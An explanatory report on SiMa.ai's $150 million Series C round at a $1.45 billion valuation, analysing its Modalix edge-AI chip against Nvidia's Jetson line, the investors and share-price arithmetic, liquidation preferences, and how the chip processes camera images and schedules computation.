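# SiMa.ai's $150 million funding round at a $1.45 billion valuation

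## SiMa.ai and the market for AI chips inside machines

SiMa.ai designs low-power computer chips that run artificial intelligence inside robots, drones and cars. On 28 September 2026, the San Jose company announced it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion and presented itself as a rival to Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. According to *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge* (Dina, 2026), the company tells customers that its chips cost less and use less power than Nvidia's.

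SiMa.ai competes with only one small part of Nvidia's business. Most of the AI chips in the news sit in data centers, where they handle both training, which builds a model from large amounts of data, and inference, which runs the finished model to get an answer, such as "pedestrian, four meters ahead" from a camera image. SiMa.ai's chips do inference on the device that collected the data, which the industry calls edge AI. Dotson (2026), in *Physical AI custom chip startup SiMa.ai raises $150M at $1.45B valuation*, uses a newer label, "physical AI," for hardware that joins AI to sensors and to actuators, the motors, brakes and grippers that let a machine act on what it senses. A drone that spots a power line and steers around it is both edge AI and physical AI, while a doorbell camera that recognizes a face is only edge AI because it doesn't move anything.

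### Why the model runs on board

A car at 100 kilometers an hour covers 27.8 meters every second. If it sent each camera image to a data center and the reply took 100 milliseconds, it would travel 2.8 meters before the answer arrived. A good connection might cut the wait to 30 milliseconds, in which the car would travel about 80 centimeters. Neither delay would rule out this approach by itself, since human drivers take far longer to react, but nobody can guarantee how long the delay will be. A mobile network that usually answers in 30 milliseconds will occasionally stall for a full second, while the car travels about 28 meters on outdated information.

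Putting the model on board takes the network out of the sum but not the delay, because the chip still needs time to compute. For years that was the real obstacle. When Nvidia launched its latest robot computer, NVIDIA quoted a robotics researcher, Scherer, who recalled that computer vision had once been too slow for decisions in real time. He credited faster models and faster computers with the change. (He was about to upgrade to the product in question, so he had reason to be cheerful about it.)

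Connections also fail outright, such as when a mining truck goes underground or a drone flies behind a hill, and the machine has to keep working or at least stop safely. Bandwidth is a problem even where the signal is good. One full-HD camera at 30 frames a second produces about 1.5 gigabits of raw data per second, and a car carries several cameras. Compression greatly shrinks the stream, but it uses power and loses some detail.

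Privacy is a weaker reason to run the model on the machine itself. A robot in a home or a hospital films people who may never have agreed to it. If the model runs on board, the footage can stay there and only the model's conclusions need to be sent elsewhere, though the manufacturer still decides whether to upload the footage.

A machine that carries its own computer has to power and cool it. A small drone with a 100 watt-hour battery and motors that draw 200 watts would fly for 30 minutes without a computer. A 10-watt computer would cut that to about 28 and a half minutes, and a 60-watt computer would cut it to 23, before counting the weight of a bigger heat sink. This is why chip makers in this market talk about watts as much as about speed. They usually state speed in TOPS, the trillions of arithmetic operations per second that a chip could perform if every part were always in use.

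Cars have more power to spare, but still a limited amount. In *SiMa.ai Sets Sights on High Performance, Low Power Endpoint AI*, Prasad, then a SiMa.ai vice president, said fully self-driving prototypes drew around 4 kilowatts. That would add a fifth to the power use of an electric car that needs 20 kilowatts to hold highway speed. SiMa.ai had not yet made a chip, but Prasad compared the 4 kilowatts with a planned design offering 400 TOPS at 40 watts and spoke of a potential hundredfold saving. Although 4 kilowatts is 100 times 40 watts, the larger figure presumably covered all the self-driving equipment in a prototype, and Prasad offered no evidence that 400 TOPS would do the same job.

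Her more modest target, 50 TOPS at 5 watts, is more useful because the chip would not need a fan. That matters for cameras sealed against rain and dust, since all the power the chip draws becomes heat inside the case.

### From a vision chip to Modalix

Krishna Rangasayee founded SiMa.ai in 2018. He had been chief operating officer of Groq, another AI chip startup, and before that he spent 18 years at Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips that AMD later bought. His last job there was running global sales, according to SiMa.ai's *CEO Bio* (2025). In an interview, Pulse 2.0's *Sima.AI*, he said the idea behind the company was that chip makers had built AI hardware for data centers and smartphones but neglected the machines in between, such as factory equipment, security systems, vehicles and medical devices.

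In January 2021, SiMa.ai opened a design center in Bengaluru, adding to its engineering teams in Silicon Valley and Serbia. The company said in *SiMa.ai Expands Engineering Team With New Design Center in Bengaluru, India* (2021) that the new staff would help turn its chip into a product. Its headquarters are still in San Jose, and *Our Story* now lists offices in eight countries, including one in Bengaluru.

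SiMa.ai released its first chip in 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics, although Rangasayee dated the first customer kits to January 2023. The company called it the MLSoC, for "machine learning system-on-chip". A system-on-chip (SoC) puts processor cores, accelerators and the connections to cameras, memory and networks on a single piece of silicon, so it can run a whole application, not just the application's neural network. SiMa.ai aimed the MLSoC at computer vision tasks such as finding scratches on parts as they pass down a production line or counting the people in a shop.

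The timing was unlucky, because vision software of that period relied mostly on convolutional networks, models that scan an image for small local patterns. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, customers soon wanted transformers, the models behind chatbots, which can also handle images and sound. Prasad had written that SiMa.ai designed the chip to cope with future workloads not yet identified. The concern was sound, since the hardware in a robot or camera may stay in service for a decade or longer and is harder to replace than a server. But the chip did not fulfil that promise. When SiMa.ai announced its successor on 9 September 2024, in *SiMa.ai Expands ONE Platform for Edge AI with MLSoC Modalix* (2024), it kept the first generation for convolutional models, in jobs such as industrial inspection and retail, and assigned transformers to the new chip.

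The company's current claims are about that successor, Modalix. It runs language models and multimodal models, which take in text, images and sound together, as well as the older vision models. SiMa.ai announced four versions, from 25 to 200 TOPS, and sells the 50 TOPS version on a module. A module is a small board that holds the SoC and its memory and plugs into a circuit board the customer designs, so a robot maker doesn't have to design the hardest part of the electronics.

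SiMa.ai announced in *SiMa.ai Next-Gen Platform for Physical AI in Production* (2025), on 12 August 2025, that the chip was in production and drew under 10 watts, and that the module was available immediately. But Dhruvanarayan (2025), the company's head of hardware, wrote the same day in *Introducing Modalix SoM* that the module was "now sampling" and would be broadly available in the first quarter of 2026. At the time of the funding news, the chip had been in production for a little over a year, and the module had probably been on general sale for half that time.

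SiMa.ai's description of its market has changed along with its chips. In 2021 the company described an "embedded edge" market worth more than $1 trillion. By September 2026 Rangasayee was telling reporters, including Dotson, that physical AI opens up a $50 trillion market, equal to about two fifths of the world's yearly economic output. The larger figure makes sense only as the size of the industries in which such machines might someday work, and neither figure can be a forecast of chip sales.

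### The product to beat

SiMa.ai wants to replace Jetson, Nvidia's family of small computers for robots and other devices. Nvidia sells Jetson as developer kits and as production modules. According to Nvidia's *Introduction to Jetson*, a team usually starts by writing and testing its software on a developer kit, which is a module already mounted on a reference board. The team then buys production modules and mounts them on a board designed for its own product.

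NVIDIA sells two generations, Orin and Thor. Orin, the older, comes in three sizes. Thor went on sale on 25 August 2025, thirteen days after SiMa.ai announced that Modalix was in production. Thor has 7.5 times Orin's computing power, according to NVIDIA (2025). The ranges below are the makers' own figures.

| Product | Peak compute | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 34–67 TOPS | 4–8 GB | 7–25 W |
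| Jetson Orin NX | 117–157 TOPS | 8–16 GB | 10–40 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 241–275 TOPS | 32–64 GB | 15–75 W |
| Jetson Thor (T4000, T5000) | 1,200–2,070 teraflops, sparse, 4-bit | 64–128 GB | 40–130 W |
| SiMa.ai Modalix module | 50 TOPS | 8 or 32 GB | under 10 W |

The figures in the compute column are not directly comparable. Thor's count operations on very short, four-bit numbers, and "sparse" means that they include operations the chip skips because a weight in the model is zero. The table is still good enough to place Modalix at the small end of the Jetson range, beside the Orin Nano, in both peak compute and power.

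The module's dimensions support the same conclusion. SiMa.ai advertises it as a drop-in replacement for the module of an unnamed "leading GPU" vendor. Dhruvanarayan said it measures 69.6 by 45 millimeters and has a 260-pin connector. NVIDIA lists the same dimensions and pin count for the Orin NX and Orin Nano. The AGX Orin is a larger board with 699 pins, so a Modalix module would not fit in its place.

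A customer who replaces a Jetson module with a Modalix keeps the board but has to adapt its software. All current Jetsons share one set of software built around CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform that much of the world's robotics AI software is written for. Nvidia said in August 2025 that more than two million developers were using its robotics software.

### Which Jetson a claim refers to

SiMa.ai's claims to be "better than Nvidia" can mean several things, depending partly on which generation of Nvidia chip is being compared. Koetsier (2026) reports Rangasayee's main claim in *AI Eating The World?* as twice the performance of the Jetson Orin for a fifth of the power. The claim does not specify which Orin, and the largest in the family has eight times the peak compute of the smallest. If Modalix draws close to 10 watts, the Orin would have to draw close to 50, and only the AGX Orin goes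 that high. But the AGX Orin has about five times the peak TOPS of Modalix, so "twice the performance" would have to refer to work done on a particular model, not theoretical speed. If Modalix draws 5 watts on a lighter job, an Orin Nano at its 25-watt ceiling would fit the claim equally well and would be much easier to beat.

SiMa.ai's older claims are even vaguer. In 2023 Rangasayee said that the company had beaten Nvidia on energy per image in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. That result was for SiMa.ai's first chip, not Modalix, and the Nvidia chip was an Orin or something older, since Thor was still two years from release. When SiMa.ai announced Modalix in 2024, it claimed more than ten times the performance per watt of "alternatives", but Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that the company had not said which ones.

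Orin is the right yardstick for Modalix on energy use, language-model speed and the work of moving software across, because the two compete for the same low-power products. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Nvidia, since Orin is its previous generation. But ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules* put the price of the cheaper Thor module at $3,000 and reported that Nvidia will keep Orin for the lower half of the range. Someone building a 10-watt camera or a light drone today would therefore be choosing between Modalix and an Orin.

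SiMa.ai plans to release new hardware with 1,000 TOPS in the first half of 2028. Koetsier reported that the company is aiming for twice the performance of NVIDIA's Thor at a fraction of the power. Dotson also compared the planned hardware with two smaller Thor modules, the T3000 and the T2000, as though customers could already buy them, but NVIDIA announced them for the first quarter of 2027. If both companies keep to their dates, the smaller Thors will have been on sale for at least nine months before SiMa.ai's new chip arrives.

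## Reading the $150 million round and the $1.45 billion valuation

The new money has to pay for the chip planned for 2028 and for Palette Neat, the software in which an AI agent writes applications for SiMa.ai's chips. According to Dina, the hardware plans include a finished system-on-chip, chiplets (small pieces of silicon that a manufacturer combines with others in one package) and "machine learning IP" (designs that other chip makers license and build into their own products). Evertiq's *SiMa.ai raises $150 million in Series C to scale Physical AI* (2026), which closely follows the company's press release, gives the same two purposes but doesn't say how SiMa.ai will divide the money between them.

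The round gives SiMa.ai less financial room than its size suggests. The middle of 2028 is 21 months after the announcement, and $150 million spread evenly over that period is about $7 million a month, in addition to revenue, which the company doesn't disclose, and any cash left from earlier rounds. SiMa.ai had raised $85 million 14 months before the announcement, which works out at about $6 million a month if it had spent all of it. The company has also missed a release schedule before. When it raised $70 million in April 2024, it promised in *SiMa.ai Secures Funds and Readies New Generative Edge AI Platform* (2024) to release its second-generation chip in the first quarter of 2025, but it did not announce production until August 2025. A similar delay to the 2028 chip could leave the company needing to raise more money before the chip has earned anything.

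### Who set the price

Fidelity Management & Research Company, a fund manager, and Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm, led the round. A lead investor negotiates the price and terms, and the others decide whether to join on that basis. Six earlier shareholders put in more money: Dell Technologies Capital, StepStone Group, Maverick Capital, Point72, Alter Venture Partners and +ND Capital. The new investors were J.P. Morgan, the State of Michigan, Baron Capital and AllianceBernstein.

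Hart (2026), in *SiMa.ai Bags $150M at $1.45B Valuation for Edge AI Chips*, wrongly counts Fidelity among the new investors. Fidelity led an earlier round in May 2021, according to the company's own announcement, *SiMa.ai Raises $80 Million in Series B Financing Led by Fidelity* (2021). A 2024 filing with the SEC, the US securities regulator, shows that one of Fidelity's funds bought its first SiMa.ai shares on 10 May 2021. Amplify invested even earlier, according to Mike Dauber, a partner there, who said in 2022 that the firm had joined every round since the first.

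The mistake matters to anyone who reads the price as an outsider's judgment of what the company is worth. An investor with no stake wants to pay as little as possible. An existing shareholder also wants to pay less, but a high price raises the stated value of the shares it already owns and lets the company sell a smaller share of itself for the same cash. The last outsider to lead a SiMa.ai round was Maverick Capital, in April 2024.

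The $1.45 billion valuation could still be right. The four new investors agreed to it, and they had no existing shares whose value it would raise. But nobody has published how much each investor paid, and if the new investors put in only a small part of the $150 million, their agreement is weak evidence. The endorsements in the press release are even weaker evidence, because the partners Evertiq quotes or paraphrases are from Amplify, Dell Technologies Capital and StepStone, all of which already owned shares.

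### From a share price to a valuation

SiMa.ai is private, so its shares have no daily market price. The $1.45 billion valuation comes from a single transaction, in which investors paid a certain price for each new share. Multiplying that price by the total number of shares, old and new, gives the post-money valuation. Subtracting the new cash gives the pre-money valuation, which is what the investors agreed the company was worth just before they invested.

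The share price itself appears in Forge's *SiMa.ai IPO*. (Despite the title, SiMa.ai has not filed to list its shares.) Forge runs a marketplace for shares in private companies and takes its figures from certificates of incorporation, the legal documents in which US companies set out their classes of shares. Each funding round usually creates a new class, named by a letter, and the latest is Series C. Forge gives 16,343,608 Series C shares at $9.18 each. The rest is arithmetic:

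- 16,343,608 shares × $9.18 = $150 million, the new money
- $1.45 billion ÷ $9.18 = about 158 million shares in all
- 16.3 million ÷ 158 million = 10.3%, the part of the company that the new shares represent
- $1.45 billion − $150 million = $1.3 billion, the pre-money valuation

The first line is a check on the sum SiMa.ai announced, because multiplying the price by the number of shares gives that sum. The second line can't check the valuation, because it works backward from it to get the 158 million shares. Such a count normally includes options that a company has promised to employees or set aside for them, so some of those shares may not exist yet.

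Before the announcement, The Information reported that SiMa.ai was in talks to raise more than $100 million at a valuation of around $1.4 billion. The final valuation of $1.45 billion may have been higher only because the company raised more money. If the reported figure was post-money, a $100 million round would imply a pre-money valuation of about $1.3 billion. Adding $150 million to that same pre-money valuation gives $1.45 billion, so investors may have put in another $50 million at about the same price per share.

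### How far the price has risen

How much SiMa.ai's valuation has risen since its 2025 round depends on which estimate of the 2025 valuation is used. Abrar's *Chip startup SiMa.ai lands $85 mn to power AI robots, autonomous cars* reports that the company declined to disclose that valuation, and it has never given a figure. TechCrunch and The Information both used an estimate of $960 million from the data firm PitchBook. Forge's estimate is $1.08 billion.

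| Measure | 2025 | September 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation, from PitchBook's 2025 estimate | $960 million | $1.45 billion | 51% |
| Valuation, from Forge's 2025 estimate | $1.08 billion | $1.45 billion | 34% |
| Price per share, from Forge | $7.09 | $9.18 | 29.5% |

The bottom row is the relevant one for someone who bought shares in 2025. A post-money valuation includes the cash a company receives for new shares, so selling them raises the valuation even if the share price stays the same. The $1.45 billion valuation is $490 million higher than PitchBook's $960 million figure, and $150 million of that difference is the new investment.

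The two 2025 valuations differ because they imply different numbers of shares. At $7.09 a share, PitchBook's $960 million corresponds to 135 million shares and Forge's $1.08 billion to 152 million. The 2026 round fits PitchBook's figure better. SiMa.ai had about 142 million shares just before the round, which is the 158 million total minus the 16 million new shares. Growth from 135 million to 142 million in a year is plausible, since the company took an investment from the memory maker Micron in April 2026 and presumably granted options to staff. A fall from 152 million to 142 million is much harder to explain, since companies rarely cancel shares on that scale. Forge may have counted some shares that SiMa.ai never issued, because a certificate of incorporation states how many shares a company may issue, which can be more than it has sold.

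A weaker argument also favors PitchBook. Startups like to announce that they have passed $1 billion, and SiMa.ai did so promptly in 2026. If it had already been worth $1.08 billion in 2025, its silence then would be a little odd.

All of this assumes that investors paid $7.09 a share in 2025, and there is some reason to doubt it. In the SEC filing, the Fidelity fund reports buying 163,147 Series B1 shares between April and October 2022 for $1,156,859, or $7.09 a share. Forge lists the same price for the round three years later.

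SiMa.ai may have sold more B1 shares in 2025 without raising the price. This is plausible because Fidelity's fund valued the B1 shares at $7.40 each in the 2024 filing and at about $7.29 in a later list of holdings, CapEdge's *Select Semiconductors Portfolio*. Alternatively, Forge may have put a 2025 date on the shares from 2022. Its entry lists 12.2 million B1 shares, worth $86.5 million at $7.09 each. SiMa.ai raised $67 million from Series B1 in 2022 and another $85 million in 2025, so the entry could cover either sum but not both. If Forge has the date wrong, the real 2025 price is unknown and the share counts calculated above are unreliable.

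Under either explanation, a share that cost $7.09 in 2022 was priced at $9.18 in September 2026, a gain of 6 to 7 percent a year, which is modest for a risky startup in the middle of an AI boom. The price rose fastest before SiMa.ai had released a chip, nearly quadrupling from $1.38 in May 2020 to $5.13 in May 2021, according to Forge. It has not quite doubled in the more than five years since, during which the company brought two chips to market.

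### Where the $500 million came from

SiMa.ai says it has now raised $500 million in total, while Forge gives $356.8 million. Forge's figure includes the new $150 million but omits some earlier funding. It is easy to mistake for a total from before the latest round, because the company's own total at that point was $355 million.

| Date | Round | Amount | Led by | Price per share | Company's running total |
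|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 or March 2020 | Two seed rounds | $4 million and $6 million | Not disclosed | $0.54 and $1.15 | – |
| May 2020 | Series A | $30 million | Dell Technologies Capital | $1.38 | $40 million |
| May 2021 | Series B | $80 million | Fidelity | $5.13 | $120 million |
| April–October 2022 | Series B1 | $67 million | Not stated | $7.09 | $187 million |
| June 2023 | Not announced | $13 million | Not known | Not known | – |
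| April 2024 | Extension | $70 million | Maverick Capital | Not known | $270 million |
| August 2025 | Series B-1, according to Forge | $85 million | Maverick Capital | $7.09, according to Forge | $355 million |
| April 2026 | Micron's investment | Not disclosed | Micron | Not known | – |
| September 2026 | Series C | $150 million | Fidelity and Amplify | $9.18 | $500 million |

Most of the amounts come from the company's announcements, which run from *SiMa.ai Raises $30 Million in Series A Investment Round* (2020) to *SiMa.ai Raises $85M to Scale Physical AI, Bringing Total Funding to $355M* (2025). The dates of the seed rounds are uncertain. Clay's *How Much Did SiMa.ai Raise?* places them in January and August 2019, while Forge places both on the same day in March 2020. The 2019 dates seem more likely because the company started in 2018 and would have needed money to pay its engineers.

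The $13 million raised in 2023 accounts for a gap in SiMa.ai's announced totals. *SiMa.ai Welcomes New Investor MSD Partners Bringing Total Investment to $187 Million* (2022) gives the total as of October 2022. Adding the $70 million raised in April 2024 makes $257 million, but SiMa.ai announced $270 million. *How Much Did SiMa.ai Raise?*, from the data vendor ZoomInfo, lists a round for the $13 million difference in June 2023.

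ZoomInfo's own total of $375 million before Series C is still wrong. It lists $137 million for 2024, which combines that year's $70 million with the $67 million from 2022. It also lists a separate $30 million for 2022, which was probably the first part of the same $67 million, and omits the $10 million of seed money. Subtracting the $30 million and adding the $10 million gives $355 million, the company's figure.

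Forge's total can be corrected in the same way. If its B-1 entry is the 2025 round, it lacks the $67 million of 2022, the $13 million of 2023 and the $70 million of April 2024. Adding this $150 million to Forge's $356.8 million gives $506.8 million. The company's own amounts add up to $505 million before Micron's contribution, and the gap of less than $2 million exists because Forge records slightly larger sums for some rounds. If the B-1 entry is the 2022 round instead, the April 2024 round is still missing and the other missing items change, but the corrected total hardly does. SiMa.ai presumably rounded $505 million down to $500 million.

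Why Forge would miss $70 million is less clear. SiMa.ai may have taken part of the April 2024 money as convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. Those notes would have added no new shares to its certificate of incorporation at that point, so Forge would not have seen that money there. This is a guess based on one small holding. CapEdge's list of the Fidelity fund's holdings includes a SiMa.ai convertible note with a face value of about $451,000, 10 percent interest and a due date at the end of 2027. The fund did not yet hold the note at the time of the earlier SEC filing.

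Micron's investment differs from the others because Micron also sells to SiMa.ai. Its memory chips are used on the Modalix modules, according to *SiMa.ai Secures Strategic Investment from Micron* (2026). A supplier can profit from a customer's growth even if the shares do badly, so its decision to invest is weaker evidence of the shares' value than a fund manager's would be.

### What the investors get if SiMa.ai sells for less

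Series C shares, which sold for $9.18 each, carry a liquidation preference, the right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company. Forge lists the preference as "1.0x" and "non-participating". "1.0x" means that holders can claim back exactly what they paid. "Non-participating" means that they must choose between that repayment and converting their shares one for one into ordinary shares, which would give them a proportional part of the sale price.

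Suppose a larger chip maker buys SiMa.ai for $600 million. The Series C holders receive $150 million if they take the preference, or 10.3 percent of $600 million, about $62 million, if they and everyone else convert. They would take the $150 million and recover their full investment, even though the company had lost almost three fifths of its value. They have to choose because their shares are non-participating. With participating shares, they would receive their $150 million first and then 10.3 percent of the remaining $450 million, for a total of about $197 million.

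The protection comes at the expense of the other shareholders. In a $600 million sale, the owners of Series B and B-1 shares would also ask for their money back, because they paid $5.13 and $7.09 a share and an equal split would give them only $3.80. After these three classes had taken $317 million, $283 million would remain for about 114 million other shares, or $2.49 each. An engineer with 10,000 ordinary shares, who might have valued them at $91,800 on the day of the announcement, would receive $24,900.

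The true figure would probably be lower, because the calculation leaves out the $150 million missing from Forge's list. If investors paid $7.09 a share for that stake and hold the same preference, each ordinary share would fetch about $1.44.

Series C holders gain by converting only if a sale brings more than $9.18 a share, or $1.45 billion in total. Below that, they get back what they invested as long as the sale price covers the combined preferences of all classes. If it doesn't, the classes would share the shortfall, because according to Forge they rank equally. In a $250 million sale, Series C holders would recover about 70 cents on the dollar if preferences total $357 million, and about half their money if the total is nearer $500 million.

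The preference also means that $1.45 billion overstates what the whole company is worth, since the calculation prices every share as if it had the same protection as the newest ones. Fidelity's fund instead valued its share classes separately in the SEC filing, at $6.39 for each Series B share and $7.40 for each B1 share. Each converts into one ordinary share, so the two would be worth the same if SiMa.ai did well. The B1 shares pay back $1.96 more in a bad sale, which seems to explain why the fund valued them about a dollar higher. By the same reasoning, an ordinary share would be worth less than either because it has no preference.

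## Following a camera image through the Modalix chip

A camera image passes through four kinds of processor on the Modalix chip before the machine can act on it. In this example, a delivery robot with a full-HD camera looks for people using YOLOX-M, a mid-sized object detector. The data sizes below are calculated from the model's dimensions, at one byte per number. Those dimensions come from a demonstration of another company's processor, published on the chip-industry site Design & Reuse.

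| Step | Block | What comes out | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image signal processor | Full-color image, 1,920 × 1,080 | 6.2 MB |
| 2 | Computer vision unit | Image shrunk to 640 × 640 | 1.2 MB |
| 3 | Machine learning accelerator | 8,400 candidate boxes with scores | 0.7 MB |
| 4 | Computer vision unit | A short list of detected objects | under 1 KB |
| 5 | Arm Cortex-A65 cores | A command, such as "brake" | a few bytes |

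### From the sensor to the motor

Each pixel in a camera sensor sits behind a tiny filter and measures a single color. The image signal processor, an Arm design, works out the missing colors from the neighboring pixels and cleans up the result. According to the preliminary brochure *MLSoC Modalix Product Family* (2024), the processor accepts up to 24 bits per pixel, which helps keep detail in both a dark tunnel and the daylight at its end. The work is the same for all 62 million pixels that arrive each second, so dedicated circuits can do it with less energy than a program. SiMa.ai listed this block as new in Modalix. Customers of the first chip had to use cameras that sent their video over Ethernet, according to TimesTech's *SiMa.ai Expands ONE Platform with MLSoC Modalix for AI*, a copy of the 2024 launch announcement.

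The computer vision unit consists of four EV74 cores from Synopsys, a chip-design supplier. It shrinks the image, rescales the brightness values to the range the model expects, rounds them and cuts the picture into blocks for the accelerator. SiMa.ai's tutorial *Run a MIPI Camera Model* explicitly assigns these jobs to the EV74 so that they don't run on the Arm cores without the developer noticing. The four cores perform 720 billion operations a second, about one seventieth of the accelerator's peak, but they can run a much wider range of image-processing code.

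The accelerator then runs the neural network, at a peak of 50 TOPS. YOLOX-M produces 8,400 candidate boxes, nearly all of them empty, each with a score for each of 80 kinds of object. These go back to the vision unit, which reduces them to a list of people by discarding the weak candidates and merging the duplicates.

The eight Arm cores run Linux and the customer's own program, which decides, for example, to brake when a person is in the path. They also handle files, network traffic and the light work between the other stages, according to SiMa.ai's *Processor backends*. The command leaves through Ethernet or a simpler serial connection, usually for a separate motor controller, a small chip that adjusts the motor current thousands of times a second. Ordinary Linux can't guarantee such exact timing. Cars and many robots connect their controllers through a network called CAN. *Heterogeneous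 computing on a system-on-chip, including machine learning inference*, a patent under the company's legal name, SiMa Technologies, includes CAN among the possible connections. The interface list in *Modalix System on Module (SoM)* (2026) doesn't include it, so a robot maker may have to add a converter.

The blocks work on different frames at the same time. If the image processor needs 5 milliseconds, the vision unit 3, the accelerator 10 and the Arm cores 2 (invented figures), each frame takes 20 milliseconds, but a new result appears every 10. Doubling the accelerator's speed would shorten that interval to 5 milliseconds, but speeding it up further wouldn't help, because the image processor also takes 5. This limit is the best argument for putting everything on one chip. Dhruvanarayan and Bittorf (2023), in *MLSoC*, a conference talk about the first-generation chip, complained that competing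 accelerators handle only the neural network and leave the rest to other hardware.

They also said that the data could stay on the chip the whole time. Modalix probably doesn't work that way in practice. Kuldeep (2026), in *The 32GB Illusion*, examined a development kit for the reseller Think Robotics and found 1.8 GB of main memory reserved for camera frames and the accelerator's inputs and outputs. But writing a 6.2 MB frame to memory and reading it back 30 times a second uses only about 370 MB per second, less than half a percent of the memory's bandwidth.

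### How a layer becomes arithmetic

A neural network is a stack of layers, and most of the work in each layer is multiplying and adding. One output value of a layer is

y = F(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are inputs, the w's are weights learned in training, b is a constant and F is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 3 and 5, weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 1, the sum is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2, and F leaves it alone.

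A typical layer in a vision model does this on a larger scale. It slides a 3-by-3 window over a stack of 64 images, so each output value needs 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 multiplications. If the layer produces 64 new images of 160 by 160 values each, it computes 1.6 million outputs with 944 million multiplications and about as many additions. An accelerator running at its full 50 TOPS would finish in 38 microseconds.

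The layer has only 36,864 weights because it applies the same ones at every position in the image. It uses each weight 25,600 times and most inputs 576 times, so an accelerator can fetch a number once, keep it beside the multipliers and reuse it.

### Three ways to write a number

SiMa.ai's first chip calculated only in INT8, a format for whole numbers that take one byte and have 256 possible values. If the weights of a layer lie between −0.5 and 0.5, dividing each half of that range into 127 steps makes each step about 0.0039 wide. A weight of 0.123 then becomes 31, which stands for 0.122, a harmless error. But if a single weight in the layer is 8, the steps have to be 16 times as wide, and a weight of 0.02 is rounded to zero.

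Modalix adds two formats of two bytes each, INT16 and BF16. INT16 has 65,536 steps instead of 256. BF16 is a floating-point format that stores a few significant digits and a separate scale for each number, so one large value doesn't make the small ones less precise. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi (2025) recalled that Google adopted BF16 for its own AI chips because, unlike older 16-bit formats, it keeps the range of the 32-bit numbers that researchers already used.

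But both formats double the memory a model takes up, and they probably slow the arithmetic too, since a 16-bit multiplier needs far more circuitry than an 8-bit one. *Modalix System on Module (SoM)* gives a single figure of 50 TOPS for all three formats, so a buyer should ask for separate ones. SiMa.ai's *Model compatibility* page calls BF16 a developer preview, but *Palette SDK version 2.1* (2026), the notes for the April software release, lists it as generally available.

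### What it costs to move a number

TSMC makes Modalix on its 6-nanometer process, and SiMa.ai says the chip uses under 10 watts. For the company's first chip, made on an older 16-nanometer process, Dhruvanarayan and Bittorf gave 8 to 10 watts for typical work but said the cooling should be able to handle 15 to 20 watts. If "under 10 watts" also describes typical work, a robot maker will need a bigger heat sink than that figure suggests.

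Within that budget, reading data from main memory can cost far more than calculating with it. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, collected energy figures for chips on a 7-nanometer process, a close relative of TSMC's 6-nanometer one. A 32-bit operation takes 1.31 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading 64 bits from ordinary main memory takes about 1,300. Applied to the layer above, with one byte per number, the figures give:

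| Where the energy goes | Energy per image | Power at 30 images a second |
|---|---|---|
| All the multiplications and additions | 2.5 millijoules | 0.07 W |
| Memory, if every multiplication fetches both its numbers | 307 millijoules | 9.2 W |
| Memory, if each number crosses once | 0.54 millijoules | 0.02 W |

Without reuse, this one layer would use nearly all of the chip's power budget, and a vision model has dozens of layers. Reuse reduces the energy spent on memory traffic to less than that spent on arithmetic. The table is only a rough guide to Modalix, whose low-power memory should need less than 1,300 picojoules. But even at 250 picojoules, the lowest figure Lee and Bruck give for any off-chip memory, fetching everything anew would take 24 times as much energy as the arithmetic. The true ratio would be higher, since 8-bit arithmetic uses less energy than the 32-bit arithmetic in the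 table.

Reading a small on-chip memory takes about a hundredth of the energy of reading main memory, according to the survey *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Fetching both numbers from on-chip memory for every multiplication would still take about 3 millijoules, slightly more than the arithmetic. Many accelerators therefore use a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which each passes its number to the next, so that one read serves a whole row. Jouppi said that Google's 256-by-256 grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times.

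A language model lets the accelerator reuse much less data. When the model answers a single user, the chip normally uses each weight only once per token. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. By Lee and Bruck's figures, reading them takes 2.7 millijoules and the arithmetic takes 0.04 millijoules, a ratio of about 60 to 1. With lower-energy memory, at 250 picojoules, the ratio would still be 12 to 1. Reading the weights also limits how fast the chip can produce text.

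### How much fits on the chip

The distributor Macnica lists 8 MB of on-chip memory for Modalix. YOLOX-M has 25.3 million weights, which take about 25 MB in INT8, roughly three times that capacity. A language model with 7 billion weights takes 7 GB in the same format, almost 900 times the capacity, and would still take more than 400 times the capacity at half a byte per weight.

The 8 MB may not include the memory inside the accelerator, which SiMa.ai doesn't publish for Modalix. The first chip's accelerator had small processors called tiles, each with 256 KB of its own memory, and four shared blocks of 2.5 MB each around them. Dhruvanarayan and Bittorf's diagram shows a 10-by-10 array. If that means 100 tiles, the first accelerator had about 36 MB, enough for all the weights of YOLOX-M with some room for images. If Modalix has as much, a mid-sized vision model might run almost entirely from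 on-chip memory. It would make no practical difference for the 7-billion-weight language model, since 36 MB is half a percent of what that model needs.

### A timetable written in advance

SiMa.ai's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip before the product ships, schedules which numbers reach each tile and when. SiMa Technologies' patent *Machine learning network implemented by statically scheduled instructions, with compiler* describes the method. The patent is not a manual for Modalix, but Dhruvanarayan and Bittorf described the first chip in the same terms, and the launch announcement called Modalix fully compatible with that chip's software.

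Each tile has one channel for moving data and another for calculating. Suppose loading a block of data takes 40 clock cycles and multiplying it takes 60. The compiler schedules the first load for cycle 0 and the first multiplication for cycle 40. The second load also starts at cycle 40 and finishes at 80, so its data is ready when the multipliers become free at cycle 100, and from then on they run without pausing. If two tiles need the same path at the same time, the compiler starts one of them later.

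The chip then doesn't need circuits to check whether data has arrived, settle conflicts over a shared path or find a route for each transfer, which saves silicon and power. The tiles also need very few kinds of instruction, perhaps fewer than 20. Once the data is on the chip, a calculation takes the same number of cycles every time, which is useful in a machine that has to brake on time.

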